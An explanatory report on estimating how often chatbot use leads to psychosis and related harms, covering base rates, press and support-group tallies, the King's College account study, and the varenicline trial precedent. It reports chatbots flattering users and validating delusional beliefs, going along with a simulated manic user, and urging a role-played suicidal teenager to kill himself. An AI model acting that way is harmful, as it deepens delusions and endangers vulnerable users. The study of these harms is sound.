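# Estimating how often chatbot use leads to psychosis and other rare psychological harms, and who is vulnerable

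## What is being counted and what would happen anyway

Chatbot-associated psychosis, usually called "AI psychosis" in the press, is psychosis that begins or gets worse while a person is using an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT. Since 2023, psychiatrists, families and journalists have described people who became delusional, manic or suicidal during long stretches of conversation with chatbots, and a few of the cases ended in death. It is much harder to say how many such cases there are, how many would have happened without the chatbot, and who is most at risk. More than a billion people use chatbots, and in a group of that size thousands of people have a first psychotic episode every week, regardless of whether they use chatbots.

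### The terms

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5-TR, defines it by one or more of three core symptoms: delusions, hallucinations and disorganized speech (Hudon and Stip, 2025, *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*). A woman who hears her neighbours discussing her through the wall of an empty house is hallucinating. A delusion is a false belief that a person keeps despite contrary evidence and that their culture does not share. For example, a man has a delusion if he is certain that his dentist put a transmitter in his tooth and takes a clean X-ray as proof that the radiologist is involved.

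Mania is a period of abnormally high mood and energy with little need for sleep. Someone who sleeps two hours a night for a week, talks without pause and puts the family savings into a company he has just thought of is probably manic. If he also believes that God appointed him to run it, he is psychotic as well. Because the two conditions overlap, a count of one will include some cases of the other.

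First-episode psychosis is the first time a person has psychosis, but in practice the term nearly always means the first time a service treats it. *Treated Incidence of Psychotic Disorders in the Multinational EU-GEI Study* used this approach and found 2,774 people with a first episode in 17 defined areas of six countries between 2010 and 2015. This kind of count records someone who hears voices at 21 and first sees a psychiatrist at 23 as a case at 23, and it misses anyone who recovers without seeing a clinician.

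Incidence is the number of new cases in a population over a period. If 27 people in a town of 100,000 adults become psychotic for the first time in a year, the incidence is 27 per 100,000 person-years, where a person-year is one person followed for one year. Prevalence is the share of people who have the condition at a given time or during a period. If 400 adults in the town are living with a psychotic disorder today, the prevalence is 0.4%. This is far higher than the yearly incidence because these illnesses last a long time. OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania is closer to a prevalence, so comparing it with a yearly incidence would be a mistake.

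The base rate is the rate at which a harm occurs in comparable people without the exposure being studied, here chatbot use. Suppose the town had 27 cases a year before chatbots arrived and the next count is 35. The eight extra cases would be weak evidence that chatbots caused harm. Counts of rare, independent events typically vary from year to year by roughly the square root of the expected number, about five in this town, so the rise to 35 could easily be due to chance.

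### Where the concern came from

The worry that chatbots could trigger psychosis began with an August 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* by Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University Hospital in Denmark. As Dolan (2025) recounts in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, Østergaard argued that talking to something that seems alive, while knowing it is a machine, produces a dissonance that could set off psychosis in predisposed people, especially when the chatbot confirms their stranger ideas. In the editorial's imaginary examples, one user believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot, and another believes that he and ChatGPT have devised a plan to save the planet. There were no verified cases then, and in *Chatbots and delusions* (2025) Østergaard described his original concern as speculation.

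Users, relatives and journalists then wrote to Østergaard about very long chatbot sessions in which odd ideas had become firm beliefs. Dolan reports that monthly views of the old editorial rose from roughly 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025. News coverage was growing at the time, and critics complained that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model had made it sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with and flatter the user. *The New York Times* and *Rolling Stone* were among the outlets that published accounts of delusional users that year.

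Østergaard's proposed mechanism for delusions depends on that sycophancy. A user prone to psychosis offers a slightly improbable thought, the chatbot supports it, the user returns with a bolder version, and the exchange repeats. For mania, he suggested four other routes: praise that lifts an already elated mood, instant replies that keep pace with racing thoughts, encouragement of heightened sexual behaviour, and lost sleep. To test this, he opened a free ChatGPT account and posed as a user who was at least mildly manic. The chatbot drafted a suggestive message to a waitress for him and wrote a grandiose pitch for a cryptocurrency tied to the movements of the planets. He conceded that this was a single conversation and that he might have steered the chatbot's replies. The test is decent evidence that a chatbot of 2025 would go along with a manic user, but it doesn't measure how often this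 makes anyone ill.

In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard says he thinks the link is causal, but calls his opinion "quite uninteresting" until someone tests the hypothesis. He asks for clinical case reports, interviews with patients, and experiments that measure thoughts, mood and brain activity while volunteers talk to chatbots. These would help establish whether and how the harm occurs, but not how often.

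Cases are also hard to count because "AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis. Hudon and Stip use the phrase "strictly as a descriptive and heuristic label". Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, likewise say that it matches no existing diagnostic category, and that the people in the published accounts mostly have delusions, with far fewer reports of hallucinations or disordered thinking. A hospital can look up everyone it diagnosed with schizophrenia last year, but it can find breakdowns that involved a chatbot only if someone recorded the chatbot use. According to the review *Characterizing the spiral*, many of the reported cases also lacked a structured psychiatric assessment, so it is often unclear whether the person had a new psychosis, a flare-up of an undiagnosed illness, or a peculiar belief that falls short of a delusion.

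### Three possibilities

Suppose a 22-year-old student talks to a chatbot every night for six weeks and becomes convinced that it is conscious and has chosen him for a mission. At least three histories could explain this.

The student may already have been becoming psychotic, with the chatbot supplying only the content of his delusion. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* recounts how people with psychosis have built the technology of their day into their delusions for over a century. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* describes patients in different decades who believed that the radio, the television or a website was sending them personal messages. A delusion about a chatbot is, on its own, poor evidence that chatbots cause psychosis, just as a delusion about a newsreader is poor evidence that television does. However, a chatbot replies to its user, and a newsreader does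 not.

The chatbot may instead have worsened or hastened the breakdown. The student had early symptoms, and without the chatbot's constant agreement and the lost sleep he would have had a milder episode, or the same episode a year later.

Or the chatbot may have caused a breakdown that would not have happened at all.

The literature classifies this in slightly different ways. *Characterizing the spiral* says AI may trigger a psychotic process, amplify it or merely be material for it, and leaves open which is right because no reported case has established cause. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) relay a list of four roles: a catalyst of new symptoms, an amplifier of early ones, a "co-author" that helps to develop a harmful story, and an object that the delusion is about. The object corresponds to content alone, while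 the amplifier and the co-author are versions of worsening. "Catalyst" could mean either hastening or causing, a distinction that matters a great deal to anyone trying to count excess harm.

Chatbots could affect psychosis in four ways, each of which would change the totals differently. If they only supply the content of delusions, the number of people who become psychotic stays the same, but more delusions involve chatbots instead of older themes such as satellites. If they make existing illness worse, relapses and hospital stays go up, while the number of first episodes may not change. They could also make psychosis start earlier in people who would have developed it anyway. If chatbots bring one case in ten forward by a year, the count rises by 10% in the first year because some of the following year's patients arrive early. In the second year the count loses those patients but gains as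 many from the third, so it returns to normal, and the only lasting change is that some patients are younger when they become ill. First episodes stay higher for as long as people keep using the product in the same way only if chatbots cause psychosis in people who would not otherwise have developed it.

Reverse causation is also possible, with psychosis leading to chatbot use. A person in the early stages of psychosis may be lonely, sleepless and full of ideas that friends no longer want to hear about, and a chatbot is available at any hour. Olisaeloka and colleagues find it equally plausible that psychiatric vulnerability comes first and leads to intensive use, which then worsens the illness. If vulnerability does lead to intensive use, heavy use would be common among patients even if it had no effect on them, and more common still if it also did harm.

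The student's history alone cannot show which of these happened, because nobody can observe the same student without the chatbot. Researchers can study a large enough population instead, if they know how many cases to expect in it without chatbot use.

### The coincidence calculation

The best general figure for how often psychosis begins comes from *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019), a review of 177 studies of adults aged 18 to 64. It pooled 44 estimates of the incidence of all psychotic disorders and found 26.6 new cases per 100,000 person-years (95% confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7). All of the studies were published by 2017, so ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, could not have affected the figure.

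DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, relaying a Bloomberg report on 3 December 2026, gives OpenAI's latest count of ChatGPT users as more than 1.2 billion a week, up from 900 million in February. This probably counts some people more than once. In a study cited by Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, OpenAI acknowledges that multiple accounts, devices and browser cookies can lead to double counting. Using one billion allows for some double counting and makes the arithmetic easy.

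The expected number of cases is the number of people multiplied by the rate and by the time:

1,000,000,000 × 26.6 / 100,000 = 266,000 new cases a year, or about 5,100 a week.

This is the figure we would expect for a billion weekly users if chatbots had no effect on anyone's mind. For all 1.2 billion, it would be about 319,000 a year. The figure leaves out relapses and mania without psychosis. If users had the same 0.4% prevalence as the invented town, a billion of them would include four million people who already have a psychotic disorder, and some of those people would get worse in any given week.

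When someone starts using ChatGPT and is hospitalized with psychosis a month later, the timing could still be a coincidence. ChatGPT gained about 300 million weekly users between February and December 2026. Among that many people, one would expect about 6,650 first episodes of psychosis in any month, including the month after they signed up.

The same calculation works for suicide. The World Health Organization estimated that about 727,000 people died by suicide worldwide in 2021, or roughly 9 per 100,000. At that rate, a population of a billion would have about 90,000 suicides a year, or 1,700 a week, even if chatbots had no effect. Some of those people will have written about their despair to a chatbot in their last days, as others will have in a diary or a message to a friend.

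### How far the answer moves

The figure of 266,000 should not be treated as a measurement. Jongsma and colleagues stress the very large variation between places more than the average.

| Rate applied to a billion users | Per 100,000 a year | Expected new cases a year | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| People aged 60–64 in the EU-GEI study | 5.5 | 55,000 | 1,100 |
| Lowest local estimate (Santiago, Spain) | 6.3 | 63,000 | 1,200 |
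| Lower end of the pooled interval | 22.0 | 220,000 | 4,200 |
| Pooled rate | 26.6 | 266,000 | 5,100 |
| Upper end of the pooled interval | 31.7 | 317,000 | 6,100 |
| People aged 18–24 in the EU-GEI study | 44.2 | 442,000 | 8,500 |
| Highest estimate (United States) | 90.0 | 900,000 | 17,300 |

Some of this spread reflects real differences between populations, and some reflects ascertainment, or how cases are noticed and recorded. For non-affective psychosis (schizophrenia and other psychoses that are not primarily mood disorders), studies that counted people arriving at a service gave a pooled rate of 17.4 per 100,000. Population registers, which cover every contact within a whole health system, gave 90.9. A researcher who took the expected number from service-based studies and the observed number from registers could find a fivefold increase even if chatbots had no effect. Another weakness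 is that 140 of the 177 studies come from Europe, while ChatGPT's users live all over the world. Jongsma and colleagues found similar pooled rates in richer and poorer countries, but they had few studies from the poorer ones.

In practice, age is the factor most likely to mislead. In the EU-GEI study, psychosis was eight times as common among people aged 18–24 as among those aged 60–64, so 100 million users in the younger group would be expected to have 38,700 more cases a year than 100 million in the older group. Nagata and colleagues point out that early signs of schizophrenia and related disorders tend to appear at the ages when generative AI use is heaviest. A comparison of users with non-users that ignored age would therefore show more psychosis among users even if chatbots had no effect. Sex and minority status also shift the base rate, though less. Men had 1.44 times the incidence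 of women, and ethnic minorities had 1.75 times that of majority populations.

As more people use chatbots, more new patients will have used one shortly before falling ill, even if use has no effect. At the pooled rate, a country with ten million adults would have 2,660 new cases a year. If a tenth of adults used a chatbot in any given month, and use had no effect, 266 of the new patients would have used one in the month before they fell ill. That number would be 1,330 if half of adults used one and 2,527 if 95% did. The count of "chatbot cases" would therefore grow almost tenfold while the total number of new cases stayed the same.

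Comparing chatbot use among patients with use among other people is informative while use is rare, but stops being informative as use becomes universal. Let *p* be the share of the population that used a chatbot in the month before, and suppose that use multiplies the risk of psychosis by *R*. The share of patients who used one is then *pR* / (*pR* + 1 − *p*). The table assumes that use doubles the risk, so *R* = 2.

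| Share of population using chatbots | Patients who used one, if no effect | Patients who used one, if risk doubles | Rise in total cases if risk doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| 95% | 95% | 97% | 95% |

In the bottom row, chatbot use has nearly doubled the amount of psychosis in the country, but 97% of new patients used a chatbot in the previous month, instead of the 95% expected if chatbots had no effect. A clinician who asked every new patient about chatbot use would not notice the difference.

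This is close to the actual situation among young adults. Buck and Maheux, in *Generative AI use and psychosis risk*, surveyed 1,004 Americans with an average age of about 23, of whom 952 had used generative AI. That counts use at any time, so the share for a particular month would be somewhat lower. For teenagers, *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* gives a figure of more than 70%.

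Asking about heavy use helps, because it is still uncommon enough to distinguish people, but some heavy users would become ill by coincidence. If 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users were very heavy users, that would be 12 million people, and at the pooled rate about 3,200 of them would have a first episode each year even if chatbots had no effect. Reverse causation is also hardest to exclude in this group. A person who is becoming manic sleeps less, talks more and has many new projects to discuss, so ten hours a day with a chatbot may be a cause of the episode, a symptom of it, or both.

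### Observed against expected

The last column of that table suggests a better measure. As chatbot use spreads, asking individual patients about it becomes less informative, while any harm becomes easier to see in the total number of cases. To find an excess, researchers would therefore compare the number of cases observed in a population with the number expected there over the same period, using the same case definition.

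Each of those conditions is easy to break. Comparing cases among chatbot users with a national rate breaks the population condition, because users are younger than the nation as a whole. Comparing this year's count with one from ten years ago breaks the period condition, because incidence can change for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Comparing press accounts with treated first episodes breaks the definition condition, and it can mislead in either direction. The few hundred published stories did not come from checking a billion users for every breakdown, so the fact that there are far fewer of them than the 266,000 expected cases is not evidence of safety, and the stories are not evidence of an epidemic either.

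The number of extra cases can be large even when the base rate is high. Suppose that chatbots cause psychosis each year in one user in 100,000 who would otherwise have stayed well. Among a billion users, that is 10,000 people a year, a serious harm by ordinary standards for a consumer product. Yet it would raise the incidence only from 26.6 to 27.6 per 100,000, a change of less than 4% and well within the uncertainty of the pooled rate. In the country of ten million adults, if all of them used chatbots, it would add 100 cases to 2,660. Chance alone changes a count of that size by about 50 from one year to the next. To detect the harm, a researcher would need a population at least that large, several years of records from before and after chatbots arrived, and a consistent way of recording cases throughout.

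## News stories and accounts volunteered by users and families

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, asked ChatGPT a question about pi. As the conversation continued, he came to believe that he and the chatbot had invented a kind of mathematics that could break encryption, and he began contacting government authorities in Canada and the United States to warn them. At about the same time a man in upstate New York, called James in Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), came to believe that ChatGPT was alive and spent $900 on a computer setup to rescue it from OpenAI. Brooks stopped believing in his discovery after a reply from Google's Gemini that the claims were impossible, and he told his story to *The New York Times*. James was still trying to rescue ChatGPT when he read the article, and within a few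 paragraphs he recognized himself in it.

James had kept the project secret so that OpenAI would not shut it down, and his friends knew only that he was excited about something involving AI. If he had missed the article, his case would probably not appear in any count.

### From a breakdown to a headline

Several things have to happen before a breakdown becomes a published case. Someone has to notice that the person was using a chatbot, and then blame the chatbot rather than cannabis, a divorce or a week without sleep. Someone has to have kept the conversation, because a reporter or lawyer will want to read it. Someone has to contact a reporter, a lawyer or a support group, and an editor has to pick this story over the others on offer. If *N* people break down while using chatbots in a given year, then

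published cases = *N* × P(noticed) × P(blamed) × P(logs kept) × P(contact made) × P(chosen),

where each probability applies only to the cases that got through the earlier steps. *N* includes everyone who fell ill during chatbot use, so it includes the coincidences.

The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns during chatbot use | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Someone notices the chatbot use | 40% | 60% |
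| That person blames the chatbot | 20% | 40% |
| Someone has kept the logs | 50% | 50% |
| Someone contacts a reporter, lawyer or group | 5% | 10% |
| An editor chooses the story | 12% | 20% |
| Share of breakdowns published | 0.024% | 0.24% |
| Published cases | 6 | 60 |

Published cases rise tenfold while the number of breakdowns stays the same, even though no step more than doubles and one doesn't change at all. Several steps can realistically rise together because a single news story can increase most of them. It prompts families to ask about chatbots, offers them an explanation, and gives them the name of a group to write to. James noticed, blamed the chatbot and made contact after reading one article. Published cases could also fall in a year when breakdowns rose, because editors who have already published sixty such stories may lose interest in the next one.

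The same table also illustrates the opposite error, underestimating the problem. In the second year, only 60 of the 25,000 breakdowns become news stories, so counting only the stories would give an estimate more than 400 times too low. But 60 stories could equally come from 300 breakdowns if a fifth were published. Nobody has measured the real publication probabilities for chatbot cases, so a count of stories gives little more than a minimum for *N*. That minimum applies to breakdowns during chatbot use, and excess harm could still be zero.

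Unreported breakdowns probably also differ from reported ones. A person who still believes the delusion sees no reason to report it, one who lives alone may have nobody to notice, and one who has recovered may be too ashamed to talk. Brooks went to a newspaper despite feeling ashamed and embarrassed. Editors also prefer surprising stories, and a man with no psychiatric history who breaks down after using a chatbot is more surprising than a man with schizophrenia who relapses. If 8,000 of 10,000 people who broke down had an earlier diagnosis, and newspapers published one in 1,000 of those cases and four in 1,000 of the rest, there would be eight stories of each kind. Readers would conclude that half of the people who broke down had no earlier diagnosis, when the true share was a fifth.

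### The press tallies

*The New York Times* seems to have the largest tally of any news organization. By January 2026, its reporters had documented more than 50 psychological crises linked to chatbot conversations since the previous year, according to *Psychiatrists Increasingly Navigating How To Treat Problems Caused By AI Chatbots*, a digest of the paper's reporting. Particle News' *Mental health services race to adapt as chatbots become patients first stop* relays an earlier total of nearly 50 crises during ChatGPT conversations, with three deaths. Official complaints are rarer, and *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* counts seven to the US Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, alleging that chatbots had caused or amplified delusions and paranoia.

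Support groups hear from more people. The main one is the Human Line Project, which Etienne Brisson, a Canadian business coach, started after a relative became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and was hospitalized involuntarily for three weeks. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* reports that by June 2026 Brisson had heard from more than 400 people with similar stories. He began by searching Reddit for posts about such experiences and inviting the writers to fill in a Google form. In the first week he messaged about 25 people and got about 10 replies, six of which involved a death or a hospitalization. That proportion is not a reliable estimate of how often severe harm occurs, because Brisson was writing to people who had already posted about a crisis, and those with the worst stories may have been the most likely to answer.

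Adding these totals together would count some people more than once, because the Human Line's moderators put members in touch with both journalists and researchers. CNN joined the group's Discord chat and reported stories from it that it had not independently confirmed. Brooks, who helped found the group, has appeared in the *Times* and on CNN, CBS and public radio, but those reports all describe one case, even if the reporters worked independently.

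Brooks also sued OpenAI in November 2025, as part of a group of lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had caused mental health crises and deaths. Lawsuits are useful as data because complaints set out dates and events in detail and often quote the conversation, and a court can order the company to hand over records that no journalist would get. But they are worse than news stories for counting cases. Lawyers look for clients who have suffered a serious loss, kept the transcript and can bear publicity, which favours deaths and long hospital stays. Lawyers also file in batches, so a jump in the number of suits may reflect only when a firm finished preparing them. The claim that the chatbot caused the harm also remains one side's allegation until a court has tested it.

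Clinicians should be a helpful source because they see patients whom reporters never meet. In January 2026 the *Times* published the experiences of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, more than 30 of whom described emergencies such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts. Many also mentioned benefits, such as patients using a chatbot to understand their diagnosis. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that a psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center had seven patients in one year whose delusions escalated after sustained conversations with AI. It also reports that a forensic psychiatrist at UC Davis Health had evaluated about 30 people facing violent felony charges, and that chatbot use had intensified the delusions of two of them before the crimes.

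Neither summary gives the recruitment method or the number of clinicians the *Times* approached who had nothing to report. This information matters more than the number who replied. If reporters asked for clinicians with chatbot stories, "30 in 100" describes those who responded and can't be read as the share of American therapists who have seen an emergency.

The forensic psychiatrist's figure looks better because it has a denominator. Two in 30 is nearly 7%, though with such small numbers the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 22%. Her figure may also have reached the public because it was unusually high. If 500 forensic psychiatrists each evaluated 30 defendants a year, and chatbots played a part in 1% of cases, about 18 of the psychiatrists would see two or more of those cases by chance alone. About 370 would see none, and a reporter writing about chatbots would have little reason to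 quote them.

The American Psychological Association used a sounder method for its April 2026 survey on chatbots and mental health. It emailed a random sample of more than 22,000 licensed psychologists, and 1,242 responded. Mega Doctor News' *Patients Increasingly Use Chatbots as Therapists, Psychologists Report* gives the completion rate as 6.3%. Because more than nine in ten did not respond, psychologists with strong views on chatbots could still be overrepresented. The problem is presumably worse in a survey on "AI psychosis" described in JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*. It received 97 submissions and surveyed the society's members, who were already interested in digital psychiatry.

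### A study filed as an incident

Incident databases try to make scattered news reports countable by giving each event one entry. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs one that gathers news articles about AI and sorts them into incidents, where harm has occurred; hazards, where it might; and complementary information. One entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, concerns a study of the health records of 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients. The database classifies it as an incident because, according to the reasoning printed with the entry and labelled "AI generated", the study "provides evidence of realized harm, not just potential risk".

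The OECD entry records a study as if it were a single event, which distorts the count in several ways. It counts the same as an entry for one suicide, however many harmed patients the researchers found. The only number in its summary is 54,000, the number of patients studied, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for the number harmed. The reasoning given for the entry also mentions suicides and legal actions that may well have their own entries, so the same harm could be counted twice. If an analyst plots entries by the date of the news coverage, harm that happened over several years will appear as one event in the week newspapers covered the study. The OECD's disclaimer that the entry does not represent its official views doesn't help anyone who downloads the entries and counts them.

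People who compile cases by hand can mix different kinds of evidence too. For Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Dangers of AI Chatbots* (2025), a psychiatrist and a student searched academic databases, news media and technology journalism from November 2024 to July 2025. Their paragraph on suicide includes a Florida mother's lawsuit over the death of her teenage son and a stress test in which a psychiatrist posed as a desperate 14-year-old, and several chatbots urged the imaginary boy to kill himself. The test is alarming, but nobody was hurt in it. The article is a commentary arguing for regulation, and its mixed list shows the range of harms, as intended, but can't be used to count cases.

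### The 185 accounts

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), from King's College London, is the most careful study of volunteered accounts. It analyses responses to a form on the Human Line Project's website, where people could report harm to themselves or to someone they knew, gathered between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing blanks, duplicates and responses with too little detail, the researchers kept 95 of 137 first-hand accounts and 90 of 100 second-hand ones. Most of the second-hand accounts came from parents, siblings, children and partners. Brisson co-wrote the paper, and two other co-authors declare unrelated research funding from OpenAI.

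Pairs of clinicians read each account and rated whether it described delusions and many other features, and a third settled disagreements. The paired raters agreed on delusions 71% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.52. That is only moderate agreement, but it probably couldn't have been much higher, because the raters had only short written accounts and couldn't question the patients.

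Delusions appeared in 102 of the 185 accounts. Of these, 58 involved grandiose beliefs and 35 involved persecutory ones. The most common theme, present in 47, was that the AI was conscious. Fifty of the 102 accounts described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. Four people had died by suicide.

| | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) | All (185) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% | 55.1% |
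| Belief that the AI is conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% | 30.8% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% | 40.5% |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% | 56.8% |
| Chatbot validated beliefs | 37.9% | 25.6% | 31.9% |
| Admitted to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% | 21.1% |
| Previous psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% (not asked) | 32.4% |
| Previous psychotic disorder | 8.4% | 3.3% (not asked) | 5.9% |

The totals in the two bottom rows, which bear directly on vulnerability, are misleading because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about earlier diagnoses, so their accounts included one only if the writer happened to mention it. The paper's headline figures, 32.4% with a previous mental illness and 5.9% with previous psychosis, therefore do not show that two-thirds of these people had been well. Among people who wrote about themselves, more than half had a previous diagnosis. The raters' judgment that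 44.9% of the accounts described a new mental illness has the same weakness, since they made it much more often for second-hand accounts (58.9% against 31.6%). The paired raters also agreed poorly on it.

Morrin and colleagues suggest that relatives may have written in about more severe cases, and that delusional people may not recognize their own delusions. The second explanation seems better, because hospital admissions, which depend little on who reports them, were almost equally common in both groups. The questions probably also contributed to the differences. The second-hand form included specific questions about whether the person had isolated themselves and whether they had described the AI as conscious, alive or real, and both were reported far more often in second-hand accounts. Validation was reported less often in these accounts, perhaps because relatives often hadn't read the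 conversation. Its absence from an account is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot didn't validate the person's beliefs, and the figure of 50 in 102 may well be too low for this group. The figure also depends on what people remembered and chose to write, since nobody checked the accounts against chat logs.

The study includes only users who came to harm, so none of these percentages is a rate among chatbot users. The four suicides are 2.2% of the accounts, but the same four would have been 0.3% if another thousand people with mild complaints had filled in the form.

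It is tempting to get at vulnerability by comparing the sample with the general population. Let *s* be the share of accounts in which the person had previous psychosis and *q* the share of all users who have had it. Let *k* be how many times more likely such users are to break down, and *r* how many times more likely their breakdowns are to reach the form. Then

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *k* × *r* × *q* / (1 − *q*).

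If *s* is 8.4%, as in the first-hand accounts, and *q* is 0.4%, as in the invented town, *k* × *r* is about 23. If everyone who breaks down is equally likely to report it, people with previous psychosis are about 23 times as likely to break down as other people. If they are half as likely as others to report a breakdown, perhaps because their families blame the old illness, *k* is about 46. If they are four times as likely to report one, *k* is about 6. We can't tell from the form which value is right. Even a correct value of *k* would describe vulnerability to breakdown in general, since people with psychotic disorders also relapse without chatbots.

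The dates have a similar problem. For the 86 accounts that gave one, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025, but the form would have produced roughly that peak even if the true rate had been flat. It opened in August 2025, shortly after news coverage took off, when a crisis from that spring would have been fresh in people's minds. It closed in February 2026, so people whose trouble began that winter had little time to recognize it and write in. The researchers point out that in April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged the sycophancy of its GPT-4o update and gave ChatGPT memory across conversations, and the timing suggests that these changes may have contributed.

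Morrin and colleagues call their findings "preliminary signal detection", which is the right use for a sample of this kind. Relatives and users describe a recognizable pattern, often grandiose and centred on the AI itself, along with consequences that survey designers might not think to ask about, such as losing custody of a child. The accounts give clinicians questions to ask and developers scenarios to test. Only 55 of the 185 accounts mentioned that the person had seen a health professional. Some of the others surely had seen one too, but counts based on medical records may still miss many people.

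### The varenicline precedent

Medicine has faced a similar problem with varenicline, a drug that helps smokers quit, which Pfizer sells as Chantix. After it came on the market, patients and doctors reported suicidal thoughts, hostility and depression among people taking it (Perrone, 2016, *US drops bold warning from anti-smoking pills Chantix, Zyban*). In 2009 the US drug regulator, the FDA, responded to the case reports by requiring a boxed warning, its most prominent kind (FDA, 2016). It also required a similar warning on another smoking drug, bupropion, and ordered the two manufacturers to run a large trial.

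The trial, known as EAGLES, ran from 2011 to 2015 in 16 countries. It randomly assigned 8,058 smokers to varenicline, bupropion, nicotine patches or placebo for 12 weeks and followed them for another 12. Neither the smokers nor the staff knew who was getting what. About half of the participants had a psychiatric diagnosis, and trained interviewers asked everyone about psychiatric symptoms at clinic visits, so the count did not depend on anyone deciding to complain. These are the shares of people with clinically significant psychiatric events, by the FDA's reckoning:

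| Treatment | No psychiatric diagnosis | Psychiatric diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Varenicline | 3.1% | 12.2% |
| Bupropion | 3.5% | 11.8% |
| Nicotine patch | 3.3% | 9.8% |
| Placebo | 4.1% | 9.5% |

Among smokers without a diagnosis, those on placebo had the most events. At their rate, a million such smokers taking a placebo would have about 41,000 psychiatric events during a similar trial. Nicotine withdrawal can cause anxiety and depression, so a drug that people take only while quitting will prompt many frightening reports regardless of its effects. The situation is fairly similar for a chatbot that people turn to when they are lonely and can't sleep.

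The results for smokers with a psychiatric diagnosis were less reassuring. Their event rate was 2.7 percentage points higher with varenicline than with placebo, with a 95% interval from about zero to 5.4. On the trial's own main measure, which counted events somewhat differently, the gap was 1.6 points and not statistically significant. Beard, Jackson and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of risk of neuropsychiatric adverse events*, reanalysed the trial to see whether it had shown that there was no effect or merely failed to find one. They found strong evidence that varenicline added no risk for smokers without a psychiatric history. For those with one, the evidence pointed the same way but was inconclusive, ruling out only increases of about seven points or more.

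In September 2016, 10 of 19 members of an FDA panel voted to remove the boxed warning from Chantix (varenicline), according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Panel Recommends Removing Boxed Warning from Chantix Label*. The FDA removed it that December but kept a milder caution about mood and behaviour. A later review, *Nicotine receptor partial agonists for smoking cessation*, pooled 22 studies of varenicline and estimated the risk of serious psychiatric events at 0.89 times that of the comparison groups (interval 0.61 to 1.29).

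So the case reports justified running a trial, even though they predicted its result poorly. The reports about chatbots may still reflect a real harm. In 1961, doctors' reports were enough to expose the danger of the sedative thalidomide, because the limb malformations it caused were otherwise so rare that even a handful of cases was far more than expected. Psychosis is too common for reports alone to show that chatbots cause it, so they need a comparison group like the one in EAGLES.

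No equivalent trial of chatbots exists, largely because it would need so many people. EAGLES could work with about 2,000 people per group because it counted 16 kinds of symptom, some of them fairly common. At the pooled rate from Jongsma and colleagues, a group of that size followed for 24 weeks would be expected to have about 0.25 first episodes of psychosis. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, a trial would need to follow roughly 90,000 people in each of two groups for a year. One group would have to stay off chatbots, which are free and built into their phones. Participants would also know which group they were in, because there is no placebo for a conversation. In the worst reported cases, people chose to use chatbots for many hours a day, and researchers could hardly assign anyone to do that. EAGLES excluded smokers whose psychiatric condition was unstable, and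 a chatbot trial would probably have to exclude similar people, though they may be most at risk.

The FDA could also order Pfizer to pay for a trial, and *Psychiatric Times* points out that chatbots reached the public without any comparable approval process or safety monitoring. A chatbot company could avoid some of the practical difficulties of a trial by randomly giving millions of its users a less sycophantic version of the same model, so nobody would have to stop using chatbots. The company would still have to find out which users became ill, and a hospital diagnosis doesn't appear in a chat log unless the patient mentions it.

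## Clinicians' case reports and nineteen users' chat logs

Clinicians sometimes have both the diagnosis and the chat log. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional who entered a psychiatric hospital agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her dead brother. Her psychiatrists, from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), had her medical history, the ChatGPT conversations that led up to her admission, and a record of the following months, which included a second breakdown. Newspaper stories rarely include all of this, so her case is a good test of how much we can learn about cause from one patient.

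### Tests for cause in a single patient

Drug companies and regulators often have to judge whether a medicine harmed someone, and most of their tests carry over to chatbots. In *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, Hammad, Afsar and colleagues (2023) ask whether the problem began a plausible time after the patient took the drug, whether anything else could explain it, and whether there is a known mechanism. They also ask whether it went away when the patient stopped the drug and came back when she restarted it. Recurrence after restarting is among the strongest kinds of evidence in drug safety. Improvement after stopping is weaker evidence because some illnesses come and go on their own, and nobody can interpret it properly if doctors treated the symptoms at the same time.

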